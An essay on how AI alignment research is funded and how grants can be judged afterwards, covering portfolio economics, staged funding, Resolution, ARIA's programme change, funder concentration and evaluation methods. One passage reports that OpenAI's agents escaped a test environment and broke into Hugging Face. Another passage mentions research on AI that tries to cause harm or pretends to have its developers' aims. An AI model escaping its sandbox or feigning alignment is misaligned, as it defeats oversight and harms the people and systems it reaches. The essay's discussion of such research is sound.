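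Researchers also have a reason to choose similar projects. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, analysed competition in which the winner takes most of the reward. Suppose two teams each have a 50% chance of solving a problem worth $100 million, and they split the prize if both succeed. If they use the same method, they succeed or fail together, and each team's expected reward is $25 million. If one switches to an equally promising but unrelated method, the chance of a solution rises from 50% to 75%. This raises the expected benefit to society by $25 million, but each team's expected reward by only $12.5 million. If switching costs $20 million, neither team will switch, even though society would benefit.

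Dasgupta and Maskin thought pure science worked much the same way, because scientists care so much about being first. A funder can correct for this by paying the extra cost of an unfamiliar approach.

OpenAI gave a similar reason for its contribution to UK AISI's Alignment Project in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. The company says it concentrates on research that needs its most capable models and a lot of computing power. It wants outsiders to do "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" in case today's methods fail. The projects draw on fields as different as cryptography, economics and cognitive science.

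This is a sensible way to divide the work, although researchers from different academic fields can still share the same assumptions. Resolution makes a stronger claim, that safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to too few lines of research, most of them purely experimental. Its founders are raising money for the alternative, so they benefit if funders believe this, but OpenAI's own reasoning gives the claim some support.

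### Several approaches at once

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, argued that funding rival approaches to one problem can be the most efficient choice, even though the funder knows that most will lose. His argument applies when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and early work is cheap compared with the finished system. In a 1961 article he gave an example, which Scherer later set out and extended.

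An air force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of showing that the design is good, in which case finishing the aircraft takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months. The last column assumes that each month of waiting costs the air force $1 million.

| Strategy | Average cost | Average time | Cost including delay |
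|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90M | 58 months | $148M |
| Two prototypes at once | $88M | 51 months | $139M |
| Three prototypes at once | $91M | 46 months | $137M |
| Up to three, one at a time | $80M | 66 months | $146M |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one. The second costs $10 million, but it raises the chance of having a good design from 40% to 64%, which saves $12 million on average. A third is worthwhile only because it saves time.

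Nelson compared only the first three strategies. Scherer added the fourth, in which the air force builds another prototype only if the last one was poor. This is the cheapest strategy but also the slowest, so the best choice depends on how valuable time is. During the Second World War, when time was very valuable, the US government initially backed five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb and took four into production.

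A funder can also combine the two approaches by supporting several projects at once and then funding a second round if they fail. In one of Scherer's examples, where each experiment has a 1% chance of success, spreading the experiments over two rounds is substantially more profitable than running them all at once, but a third or fourth round adds little. Scherer assumed that researchers learn nothing from failures. If early failures help them choose the next experiments, as they often should in alignment research, the case for a second round is stronger.

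### Scoping twenty lines before backing four

Staged funding starts with small grants, then continues funding only the most promising projects. Suppose exactly one of 20 research lines will work, and following any of them to the end costs $10 million. The funder could support them all, or it could first pay $0.5 million to scope each one, then give $10 million each to the four most promising. The table assumes an 80% chance that those four include the line that will work.

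| Strategy | Total cost | Chance of funding the good line | Cost per good line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund all 20 | $200M | 100% | $200M |
| Fund five at random | $50M | 25% | $200M |
| Scope all 20, then fund four | $50M | 80% | $62.5M |

Scoping is worthwhile here if it keeps the good line more than 25% of the time, which is how often the funder would keep it by choosing five lines at random. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* likewise favors parallel work only if early effort can substantially reduce the uncertainty. If the lines look no different after $0.5 million of work on each, the funder has wasted $10 million on scoping.

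Even successful scoping has a 20% chance of dropping the only line that works. Funding all 20 removes that risk for an extra $150 million, which is worthwhile if a working method is worth more than $750 million and the money has no better use. But if the funder knows of 60 other lines, of which three will work, it could scope all 80 and continue 16 for $200 million, and expect to keep 3.2 good lines instead of one.

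Scoping also delays the research. If the delay is a year and again makes the research about a fifth less likely to be ready in time, an 80% chance of keeping the good line is worth about as much as a 64% chance without the delay. Funding all 20 lines immediately is then better if a working method is worth more than about $420 million, again assuming that the money has no better use.

The example is unusually favourable to spreading money, because exactly one line works. Funding ten of the 20 gives a 50% chance of including it, whereas ten independent lines with a 5% chance each would give a 40% chance that at least one works. Dasgupta and Maskin observed that basic research sometimes has only one right approach, which nobody can identify beforehand. In alignment, all 20 lines might fail.

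### From Timaeus to Resolution

The research organisation Timaeus began with something close to a scoping grant. In late 2023, four regrantors on Manifund gave its founders a total of $143,200 to explore developmental interpretability. Researchers in this area use singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to look for sudden changes during a network's training that produce structure inside it. According to Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, success meant finding out whether the approach was viable, not producing major results.

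One of the regrantors, Evan Hubinger, had mentored the project's leader, Jesse Hoogland, and so knew things about him that most donors didn't. Timaeus later received more funding, including $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Richardson thinks it would probably have received that funding anyway, and that the regrants mainly let the team start several months earlier. Hoogland is more confident that the regrants helped Timaeus raise the later money, because other funders could see who had backed the work and why.

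Richardson worked for Manifund and presented Timaeus as one of three regrants that had gone especially well, so the case is not evidence of how often such grants succeed. He also admitted that he was not well placed to judge the research, though he thought it had shown the approach was worth pursuing.

In 2026, Hoogland and three colleagues from Timaeus founded Resolution with researchers from UK AISI. Coefficient Giving granted the new organisation $160 million, more than 1,000 times the size of the first regrants. This growth shows that funders gained confidence in the people and that much more money had become available, but it doesn't measure research success. UK AISI's researchers and the plan to automate alignment research were also major reasons for the grant.

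The grant provides $108 million in base funding and another $52 million if Resolution shows it can hire people and use computing power. This limited staging protects Coefficient Giving from paying for unneeded capacity, but it doesn't stop the funding if the research turns out badly. Resolution may face a stricter test later, because it plans to seek larger sums from several funders once it has shown success with partly automated research. It has said it may need at least ten times its original target of $100–150 million.

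Resolution calls its research a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail". They include scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems that are too capable to check directly), learning theory, game theory and the study of the characters that models adopt. It puts them in one organisation mainly because partial successes may combine. For example, debate could be safe in theory but useless if training never leads a model to the safe way of debating. Learning theory might show how to train a model to debate that way.

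Suppose two research lines each have a 10% chance of full success and a 30% chance of partial success. If their results are never combined, the chance that at least one fully succeeds is 19%. If two partial successes can be combined into a full success half the time, the chance rises to 23.5%. Resolution argues that such combinations need frequent contact, since groups that share ideas every six months would get only a few chances to combine their work before superintelligence arrives.

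The same arrangement also makes the research lines' outcomes correlated. All the research directors report to Geoffrey Irving, the lines share one initial funder, and Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automating research. If automation works badly, every line will suffer. The directors' freedom to choose their own research and staff should reduce the risk that they all make the same scientific mistake, but it can't do much about their shared dependence on automation.

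Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the new organisation in issue 461 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He valued its independence, which would let it raise the alarm if AI companies were doing something dangerous. That benefit doesn't depend on any of its methods working. Resolution also hopes to find evidence of why alignment is hard, and a clear demonstration that several methods fail could help a government decide whether to restrict AI.

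### How ARIA stopped a competition

For one part of its Safeguarded AI programme, ARIA first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months developing full proposals for a new machine learning organisation (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). It planned to then give £18 million, about 30% of the programme's £59 million, to a single non-profit. ARIA opened this second stage to everyone, including teams that had not taken part in the first, with a deadline of 1 October 2025 (ARIA, 2025).

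Shortly before the deadline, ARIA cancelled the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think that many of the abilities the new organisation was supposed to develop would soon appear in commercial models anyway, so the grant would have much less counterfactual impact. He told colleagues that he would more likely than not select no team, and ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they should stop immediately.

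This was a judgement, since Dalrymple doesn't describe any threshold for stopping that ARIA had set in advance. He hadn't realised that stopping so late was possible until his colleague suggested it. The new information came from outside the programme rather than from the proposals ARIA had paid for. The stages helped mainly because ARIA had not yet committed the £18 million when the facts changed. A funder can get this benefit by holding back most of the money until later, without predicting what might change.

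The cancellation hurt the applicants. The first-stage teams had spent months on their proposals, and new applicants had presumably nearly finished theirs. If a funder often cancels competitions late, the best researchers may stop entering them.

Nora Ammann, who previously led PIBBSS, has since taken over the programme. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan from May 2026, moves the £18 million to open-source tools that help AI agents and people model systems mathematically and prove that those systems meet their specifications. ARIA had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions against a proven standard. The plan's second reason for changing direction is that timely international agreement now looks less likely, so the programme focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

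The new plan may produce useful results sooner, but it makes the programme more dependent on commercial AI models becoming good at writing proofs. If they don't, the tools will be much less valuable. An organisation that trained its own models for this purpose would have reduced that risk. Dalrymple's evidence about recent models suggests that they will, but the programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge the change.

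ARIA's new cybersecurity call has much shorter stages. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each system they build. ARIA reviews applications every quarter and may decide to fund none of them. Short cycles suit security software because it either withstands an attack or doesn't. Alignment theorists could rarely show comparable progress in eight weeks, and if their funding depended on doing so, they would have a reason to choose smaller questions.

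### What one funder's grants added up to

A funder's portfolio may not match any plan. In late 2024, an outside analyst spent a few hours sorting Open Philanthropy's published grants for technical AI safety that year. The grants totaled $28 million, of which 68% was for evaluations and benchmarks. The analyst found that funding for everything else had fallen by about 80% since 2022, and worried that evaluations would detect dangerous systems once they existed without preventing anyone from building them.

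An Open Philanthropy employee agreed with much of the analysis and explained that many of the grants came from a single call for proposals on evaluations. The comparison with earlier years was unfair because the website didn't yet list every grant and two months of the year remained. The employee also argued that evaluations can persuade people to adopt safeguards, especially costly ones. Another comment pointed out that a separate programme paid for much of the training of new researchers.

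The analyst's total was indeed too low, since Coefficient Giving's later figure for 2024 is $46 million. If the two totals use the same categories, evaluations could have received from 41% to 80% of the money, depending on what the missing $18 million paid for. Even 41% is a large share for work that all depends on the assumption that developers or governments will act on the findings. The employee gave a reason to believe this assumption, but the grants are still just as correlated.

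The 2025 grants varied widely in size. The Next Web reports that Coefficient Giving awarded $36.6 million to Redwood Research in November 2025. Redwood studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are trying to, and how models might pretend to have the aims their developers want. This grant makes up about 23% of the 2025 total of $157 million, if that total includes it. The 2026 grant to Resolution is larger than the 2025 total, and much of it will pay for theory.

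Evaluations probably no longer dominate the portfolio as they did in 2024, but a few organisations now receive much of the money. That can be reasonable if a few teams produce most of the value and the funder can recognise them. It is riskier if the funder can't recognise them, because a mistake about one large organisation may waste as much money as mistakes about 100 smaller ones.

### Few funders, with wealth in the same industry

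The funders also form a portfolio. According to the mid-2026 estimates, Coefficient Giving supplied more than 70% of charitable funding in 2025 and will supply more than half in 2026. A researcher whose idea it rejects has few other funders of similar size to approach. Project Hindsight found that successful researchers with unpopular approaches had often moved and found new funders, which is harder when one organisation has most of the money.

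New donors should reduce this dependence, but much of their wealth comes from AI companies. The Next Web traces the projected $40 billion a year in new giving to an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion for philanthropy and could give away 10% of it each year. If the companies' value fell by half, donors giving at the same rate would provide $18.5 billion a year. If they had first sold half their shares and put the money into assets that kept their value, they would provide almost $28 billion.

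The Next Web argues that such a fall would shrink the budget for scrutinising AI just as the need for it grew. That wouldn't apply if the fall happened because AI progress had stalled. But if a price war had cut the companies' profits, equally dangerous systems would still be in use, and if a serious accident had frightened investors, safety research would be needed more than before.

Donors' interests could also affect what researchers feel free to say. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI helping investigate. Redwood's large grant came from Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mostly from Facebook. An investigator who relied on donors with OpenAI shares would have to publish findings that might make those donors poorer.

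Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving defends the role of philanthropy by arguing that governments move too slowly and AI companies shouldn't regulate themselves. He also rejects the label "the Anthropic Foundation" for his organisation. His argument is a good reason for charities to pay for independent scrutiny now, but it doesn't address what happens if most charitable money comes to depend on the companies being scrutinised.

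Having many backers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Losing any one backer would hurt the Alignment Project less, but UK AISI counts four large technology companies among its supporters, and an AI downturn would hurt all four. Applicants also go through a single selection process, however many organisations pay for it. A second funder with its own judgement would give a rejected idea another chance, as Manifund's regrantors gave Timaeus its first chance.

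## Judging grants after the fact

A second funder is most useful if its judgement is both independent and good, and donors can tell whether it is good only by looking at what the funder's grants achieved. Counting papers is the easiest method, but it mainly shows that researchers were busy. Comparing grant winners with applicants who narrowly lost takes far more work but comes closest to showing what difference the money made.

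### Counting outputs

To count outputs, an evaluator needs the grantees' reports and a list of their publications. The evaluator adds up the papers, software and events that came from the grant, and may divide the total by the money spent.

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) includes a count of what the grantees did. The institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, ran a competition in 2015 for research on making AI robust and beneficial. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000, and 37 projects won funding. After a year and a half, the institute reported that grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or attended 87 workshops.

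These totals don't show whether anyone used the papers, or whether the researchers would have written them anyway. Open Philanthropy became more concerned that some applicants present work they already planned to do as safety research. Counting papers can't reveal this, because a relabelled paper adds as much to the total as a new one.

Counting papers also gives sound and unsound ones equal weight. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers for several signs of rigour. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to refute its central claim. Navaie assessed all ten alone, and with so few papers, the true share of alignment papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%.

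### Expert ratings

To rate a grant, an expert in the field needs the original case for it and evidence about its results. The expert compares those results with what the funder hoped for and assigns the grant to a category. The rating can take account of quality, but it depends heavily on how much the expert can find out.

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) rated 23 grants from two of the fund's rounds. Some had nothing to do with AI, because the fund then supported many kinds of work intended to improve the long-term future. Sempere relied mainly on brief web searches done at least two years after the grants were made.

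| Rating | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or beat expectations. If all six grants with little information had also done so, the share would be 74%. Sempere excluded five more grants because of possible conflicts of interest, and including them would widen the range from 48–74% to 39–79%.

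Some of the ratings are based on results several steps removed from reducing risk. For example, the fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about alignment, and the average views on his videos rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated this grant more successful than expected, but noted that its value depends on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider social change.

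Readers drew opposite conclusions from the ratings. One thought that results this good meant the fund was taking too little risk. Another pointed out that about as many grants had done better than expected as worse, which suggested that the fund had forecast well. The ratings can't show who was right, because they don't distinguish a grant that did somewhat better than expected from an enormous success. As a third reader noted, one grant could have produced 99% of the total value.

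Sempere also found that people who had already done similar work did significantly better. A funder could avoid some failures by backing only such people, but would exclude anyone who couldn't afford to start without pay.

Open Philanthropy's 2017 review also includes expert ratings from Daniel Dewey, the organisation's programme officer for AI risk. He thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine others were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them directly. He had low confidence in these ratings because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. He had also helped the institute run the competition, so he was partly judging his own work.

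### Case studies of impact

A case study can explain how a result reached the people who used it. Martin Buxton and Stephen Hanney developed the Payback Framework for this purpose at Brunel University in the 1990s, originally for health research. An evaluator collects documents, interviews the researchers and possible users, and follows the project from the choice of topic to its final effects. The evaluator then records benefits under five headings:

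- new knowledge
- better-targeted future research and trained researchers
- better-informed policies and products
- better health
- wider economic gains

Each case has the same structure, so a panel can score and compare them. For alignment research, the benefit would be a lower risk of harm rather than better health. An evaluator could rarely observe that benefit, but could still record, for example, that a project had trained three researchers or led a developer to change a test.

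Britain's Research Excellence Framework helps decide how much public research money each university receives. Since 2014, universities have submitted short case studies that describe, with evidence, how their research affected the world outside academia. Panels of academics and research users score each case study for the reach and significance of the effect. Impact counted for 20% of a university's result in 2014 and 25% in 2021.

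In 2014 the panels put about 84% of the impact they assessed in the top two of five categories. Universities chose their best examples, so this doesn't mean that 84% of British research had that much impact. Tracing drugs and weapons back to their origins has the same selection problem. Authors also have a reason to overstate their research's impact, because a good story brings in funding.

Manifund's 2025 review of its own regrants, by Richardson, is closer to a set of informal case studies. Besides the early funding for Timaeus, it covers $37,000 for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, and $9,000 for a survey of AI safety research. ChinaTalk grew from 26,000 to 51,000 subscribers after its first regrant, but it also received other funding. The survey appeared as planned but got about half as many upvotes as the previous edition. Richardson would still have supported it even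 knowing this in advance, while Neel Nanda, one of the two regrantors who funded it, was less enthusiastic.

Richardson called these judgements "low-confidence hot takes", and Manifund was raising money for its next round of regranting when he published them.

Scott Alexander, who funds a wide range of projects through his blog, Astral Codex Ten, published a more complete follow-up. His *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* covers projects that had received about $3 million in total, including several that had failed. It relies on what grantees told him, and some didn't reply. Alexander was most ambivalent about the science grants, because many had led to papers but he couldn't tell whether anything useful had changed.

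He also tried a rough financial check. Start-ups that came out of the grants were worth about $50 million, and an early investor would typically have owned 5%, a stake worth $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants had gone to such start-ups, so the other four-fifths would be worth $10 million if they did equally well. The weak point is the assumption that charitable projects did as well as the start-ups, whose value came largely from a single company.

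### Citation links

Evaluators can avoid choosing only favourable cases by tracing all of a funder's grants through citations, and the database from Wang and colleagues lets them do this. They find the papers that came from each grant, then the later documents that cite those papers. The database has 1.8 billion citation links and covers 5.8 million news items as well as patents and policy documents. Funders differ in what they count as success, so users can choose which kinds of impact to examine.

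This method misses private use inside AI companies and many alignment ideas that researchers publish only as blog posts. It can also overstate a funder's role, because a paper that acknowledges three grants appears among the results of all three.

Wang and colleagues also predict which topics and researchers will have the most impact. A funder who relied on these predictions would tend to favour work that resembles research people already cite, which is a poor way to find neglected ideas.

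### Comparing winners with near misses

None of these methods shows what would have happened without the grant. A funder can estimate this by comparing applicants who scored just above the cut-off with those who scored just below it. Since reviewers can barely tell these applicants apart, any later difference between the groups should be mostly due to the grant. The evaluator needs the scores of rejected applicants as well as funded ones, and has to look equally hard for the results of both groups.

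Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren made this comparison for NIH grants in "The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity" (2011). A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. A likely reason is that many researchers who narrowly missed a grant found money elsewhere. Sabrina Howell found a much larger effect in "Financing Innovation" (2017), which examined small grants from the US Department of Energy to young companies. An early-stage grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital.

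The comparison can answer two different questions if rejected applicants find other funding. Suppose 30% of winners and 20% of near misses produce a useful result, and half the near misses receive similar money from someone else. The funder's own grants then raise the success rate by 10 percentage points. The effect of having money at all is larger:

effect of funding = (30% − 20%) / (1 − 50%) = 20 percentage points

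A funder deciding whether its own programme is worthwhile needs the figure of 10, while someone asking whether the field needs more money needs the figure of 20. Like the NIH patent estimate, these figures may not apply to the strongest applicants.

Apparently no AI safety funder has published such a comparison, although at least one has had enough applicants to try. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that the Long-Term Future Fund paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. It accepted half of the applications that were not obviously unsuitable, so it also rejected more than 300 of them.

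*The Grant Decision Boundary*, from the Long-Term Future Fund, describes projects that narrowly won or missed funding, such as six more months of independent research on detecting deception. The fund fictionalised the details to protect applicants, so outsiders can't find out what happened to the projects, but the fund could have.

### What one round of grants can show

If a few exceptional successes produce most of the value, a single round provides very little evidence of the funder's skill. Suppose a good funder's grants each have a 5% chance of being a hit, and a poor funder's have a 2% chance. The probability of no hits among 23 grants, the number Sempere rated, is then 31% (0.95²³) for the good funder and 63% (0.98²³) for the poor one.

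The last column shows how confident a donor should be that a funder is good, if the donor initially thought good and poor funders were equally likely.

| Hits among 23 grants | Chance for a good funder | Chance for a poor funder | Chance that the funder is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 63% | 33% |
| One | 37% | 29% | 56% |
| Two or more | 32% | 8% | 81% |

A donor learns almost nothing from seeing one hit. If the two funders each make 23 grants, the good one will have more hits only slightly more than half the time. They will tie about a third of the time, and the poor funder will have more hits about one time in seven.

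With 200 grants from each funder, the donor could set a pass mark of eight hits. A good funder would pass 79% of the time and a poor one 5%. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, according to EA Funds, the organisation that ran it. That is enough for such a test if evaluators can agree on what counts as a hit and find out what happened to every grant.

### Hindsight bias

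Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was predictable. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas and told some of them how it ended. Those who were told rated that ending as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people also rate the same medical decision as better reasoned when the patient survives.

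In July 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $100,000 for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, a critic could find no trace of the game.

The manager who assessed the application agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect and said he probably wouldn't make it again. But he added that money had been abundant in 2022, good projects had been hard to find, and most early-stage ventures produce nothing. These are reasonable points, and a written forecast from 2022 could have shown whether he had expected the risk.

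Selective memory can also make funders too confident in their doubts. Alexander recalled that whenever he had liked an idea but couldn't see how it would lead to anything useful, his doubt had almost always proved correct. He may be right, but people remember doubts that proved correct more easily than doubts that were wrong.

One remedy is to have an evaluator who sees only the original application judge whether the decision was sensible, while someone else judges what the grant achieved.

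### Dividing the credit

Most successful projects have several funders, each of which can plausibly claim to have been essential. Suppose a project worth 100 needs grants from both funders A and B. Each funder made a difference of 100, because the project would not have happened without its grant, so together they can claim 200. But if either grant alone would have been enough, neither funder made a difference, and together they can claim 0.

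Sempere mentions the Shapley value as a way to divide the credit. It averages the difference a funder makes over every order in which the funders could have joined. For two funders, A's share is

½ × (value with A alone − value with neither) + ½ × (value with both − value with B alone)

| | The project needs both grants | Either grant is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Difference A made, given B's grant | 100 | 0 |
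| Difference B made, given A's grant | 100 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each funder | 50 | 50 |

Shapley values add up to the value of the whole project, so they suit a report on what a group of funders achieved together. When funder A is deciding whether to give, the difference its grant would make is more useful. If funder B will certainly pay for everything, A should spend its money elsewhere, whatever its Shapley value.

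Open Philanthropy tried to identify the difference its grant made to the Future of Life Institute's competition. When it decided to contribute, eight of the 37 projects were below the funding cutoff. Judging by their first-year reports, six went fairly well and two made less progress than expected. These eight projects are a better test of the grant than all 37, though the institute might have funded some of them anyway by giving other projects less.

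Open Philanthropy also took much of the credit for four projects that would probably have failed the first round without the support of its adviser Dario Amodei, who sat on the selection panel. Howie Lempel, who handled the grant, thought the contribution was worth the money but was less sure it was worth the substantial time he spent on it.

### Missing results and public failures

Evaluators often can't find failed projects, because a researcher whose idea didn't work has little reason to write it up. But a project with no visible results hasn't necessarily failed. When Sempere followed up some grants that seemed to have produced nothing, he found that a few had results that were unpublished or hard to find. Some grantees also have good reasons for privacy. Of the Long-Term Future Fund's 327 grants in 2022 and early 2023, 52 went to people who asked the fund not to report on them publicly.

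A frank account of a failure can be more informative than a rating of "not successful". One founder closed a small company in 2026 after trying to build a platform for automated safety research. He explained that commercial coding tools had overtaken several parts of his product, and that he had waited six to ten months too long to produce results that outsiders could judge. He also warned that small sums can keep a project alive without giving it a real chance to succeed. A funder considering a similar platform could learn from each of these points.

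Publishing other people's failures is harder to justify than publishing one's own. Sempere kept most of his individual assessments private because a negative review could hurt someone who had taken a sensible risk, and a mistaken one could do lasting damage. Open Philanthropy mostly avoided naming projects for similar reasons. If funders punish honest failure in public, applicants will propose projects that are less likely to fail and reveal less about what went wrong.

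Readers can't check ratings that are kept private. One reader told Sempere that a success rate meant little if readers couldn't see what counted as failure. A reasonable compromise is to publish the criteria and the totals, show the individual assessments to a few outside evaluators, and name a failed project only if the grantee agrees. Exceptions may be necessary for fraud, where the grantee didn't take an honest risk.

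Even a funder that wants evaluations may struggle to get useful ones. In 2024 a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund agreed that the fund should publish more evaluations, but said it had commissioned some and was unhappy with the results. One reader suggested spending about 2% of grant money on external evaluation, which would have been about $700,000 of the fund's lifetime total of just under $35 million.

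### Paying after success

Retroactive funders pay for projects that have already succeeded, to avoid having to predict which ones will. Researchers still need money to start, so private investors provide it in return for impact certificates, which are shares in any later payment.

Manifund gives the example of a forecaster who asks for $5,000 to build a model. An investor pays $3,000 for half the certificates, which values the project at $6,000, and other investors supply the rest. Three months later the model helps hospitals prepare for a pandemic. A foundation decides this was worth $18,000 and buys all the certificates, so the first investor receives $9,000. For legal reasons, investors on Manifund could only donate their profits to charity.

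In theory, investors would compete to find projects that foundations had overlooked, and would lose their own money when they chose badly. *What happened to impact markets* traces the idea to Paul Christiano and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

The first trial on Alexander's blog concerned forecasting projects, not AI safety. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results*, the organisers promised at least $20,000 for successes, and investors backed 18 projects. Six months later, five judges decided what each project was worth. Some had failed and their investors lost everything, while others were worth far more than investors had predicted. Astral Codex Ten later reported that one person made 25 times their investment.

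A second round in 2024 had trouble attracting participants. Alexander spent $1.35 million funding 33 projects directly and hoped to offer the remaining 317 proposals to investors. About 140 applicants were interested and eligible, but only 44 had completed the paperwork by the time of his announcement. Manifund nevertheless gave its certificate programme seven out of ten in a review of 2023.

The trials showed that people will buy certificates and that judges can put a price on results after six months. They didn't test whether investors choose better projects than grantmakers. A 25-fold return is weak evidence of skill, because someone in a group of investors will usually do well by luck. If 50 people each back a random project with a one in ten chance of a tenfold return, there is more than a 99% chance that at least one of them gets it.

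The lack of any penalty for harm is more serious. Suppose a project costs $1 million and has an equal chance of doing $4 million of good or $10 million of harm. Counting its cost, it leaves the world $4 million worse off on average. But investors who put up the $1 million receive $4 million if it goes well and nothing if it goes badly, so their average profit is $1 million. Hypercerts' *Retrospective funding*, a guide to one system of certificates, warns against using the method where serious harm is possible, because such a market can't impose penalties afterwards.

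A foundation that funds projects retroactively could promise to pay no more than a project's expected value at the start. A project whose expected harm outweighed its expected benefit would then earn nothing, even if it turned out well. But someone would have to estimate the chance of harm from what people knew at the time, and retroactive funding was meant to avoid that kind of judgement.

Retroactive funding for alignment research has two further problems. First, investors want compensation for waiting, so one who requires a 20% annual return would pay only $23 today for a guaranteed $100 in eight years. Debate has already gone longer than that without practical use. Second, Hypercerts points out that retroactive funding adds only complexity if people learn nothing new about a project's value after it starts. Judges may learn within a year whether a probe works but never learn whether it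 prevented a catastrophe. Retroactive funding is therefore much better suited to prizes for narrow, harmless results that someone can check quickly.

### What to record when making a grant

A grant is much easier to evaluate later if the funder writes down what it expects before paying. For the $2 million sabotage probe, the record might look like this, with illustrative numbers.

| Review date | Event | Chance with the grant | Chance without it |
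|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | The probe beats a second AI model that reads the agent's outputs, on types of sabotage it was not trained on | 40% | 15% |
| 3 years | An outside team confirms that it detects sabotage nobody staged | 20% | 8% |
| 5 years | A developer uses it on a live system | 6% | 3% |

Each event used to judge a grant should be specific enough that two strangers would agree on whether it happened. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* applied this approach to 18 AI safety proposals in 2026. For each proposal, an AI system forecast whether named outsiders would act on the project's new work by the end of 2028, in a way that was publicly recorded and required substantial resources.

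For a project on how AI systems could trust their successors, full funding of $144,000 raised the forecast from 22% to 33%. For Timaeus, $589,000 raised it from 46% to only 49%, which suggests that much of the expected result didn't depend on the donor. The author works for the company that makes the forecasting tool, and nobody can score most of these forecasts yet.

Forecasting fairly common events also reduces the small-sample problem. A donor needs about 200 grants to distinguish a 5% hit rate from a 2% one, but only about 40 to distinguish a 50% success rate from a 30% one equally well. If a grantmaker gives each of 30 projects a 20% chance of success and only one succeeds, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because if the forecasts were right, there would be one success or none only about 1% of the time. But early events are only a proxy for eventual use, so a funder that predicts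 first-year results well may still choose projects that nobody ever uses.

The record should also state what would count as failure. For the probe, that could mean doing no better than the second AI model after a year, in which case the funder would not renew the grant for the same approach. A project that tests the idea properly and publishes a negative result is still useful to the funder, so the funder should record it separately from one that ended without anyone learning whether the idea worked.

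The funder should also keep records of rejected applicants, including their scores and the reasons for rejecting them. The application form can ask for permission to contact them later. At each review date, the funder can then ask the same questions of winners and applicants who narrowly missed funding, including who else paid for their work. It should search equally hard for both groups' results, because only winners have to send reports.

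Review dates should extend well beyond the end of the grant. A review after one year can show whether the work happened, but one-year reviews would have missed nearly every practical use of alignment research so far. A short check after ten years would cost little if the funder has kept the original forecasts and everyone's contact details.

Funds don't always last long enough to judge their grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers announced in 2026 that they were closing it. *Closing the LTFF* explains that the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, so a new team should build its own reputation under another name. Each forecast of a grant's results should therefore include the name of the person who made it, and someone outside the fund should keep a copy. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports from the new Transformative AI Fund, including assessments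 of impact. Three months is too soon to judge most research, but the first report could include the forecasts.
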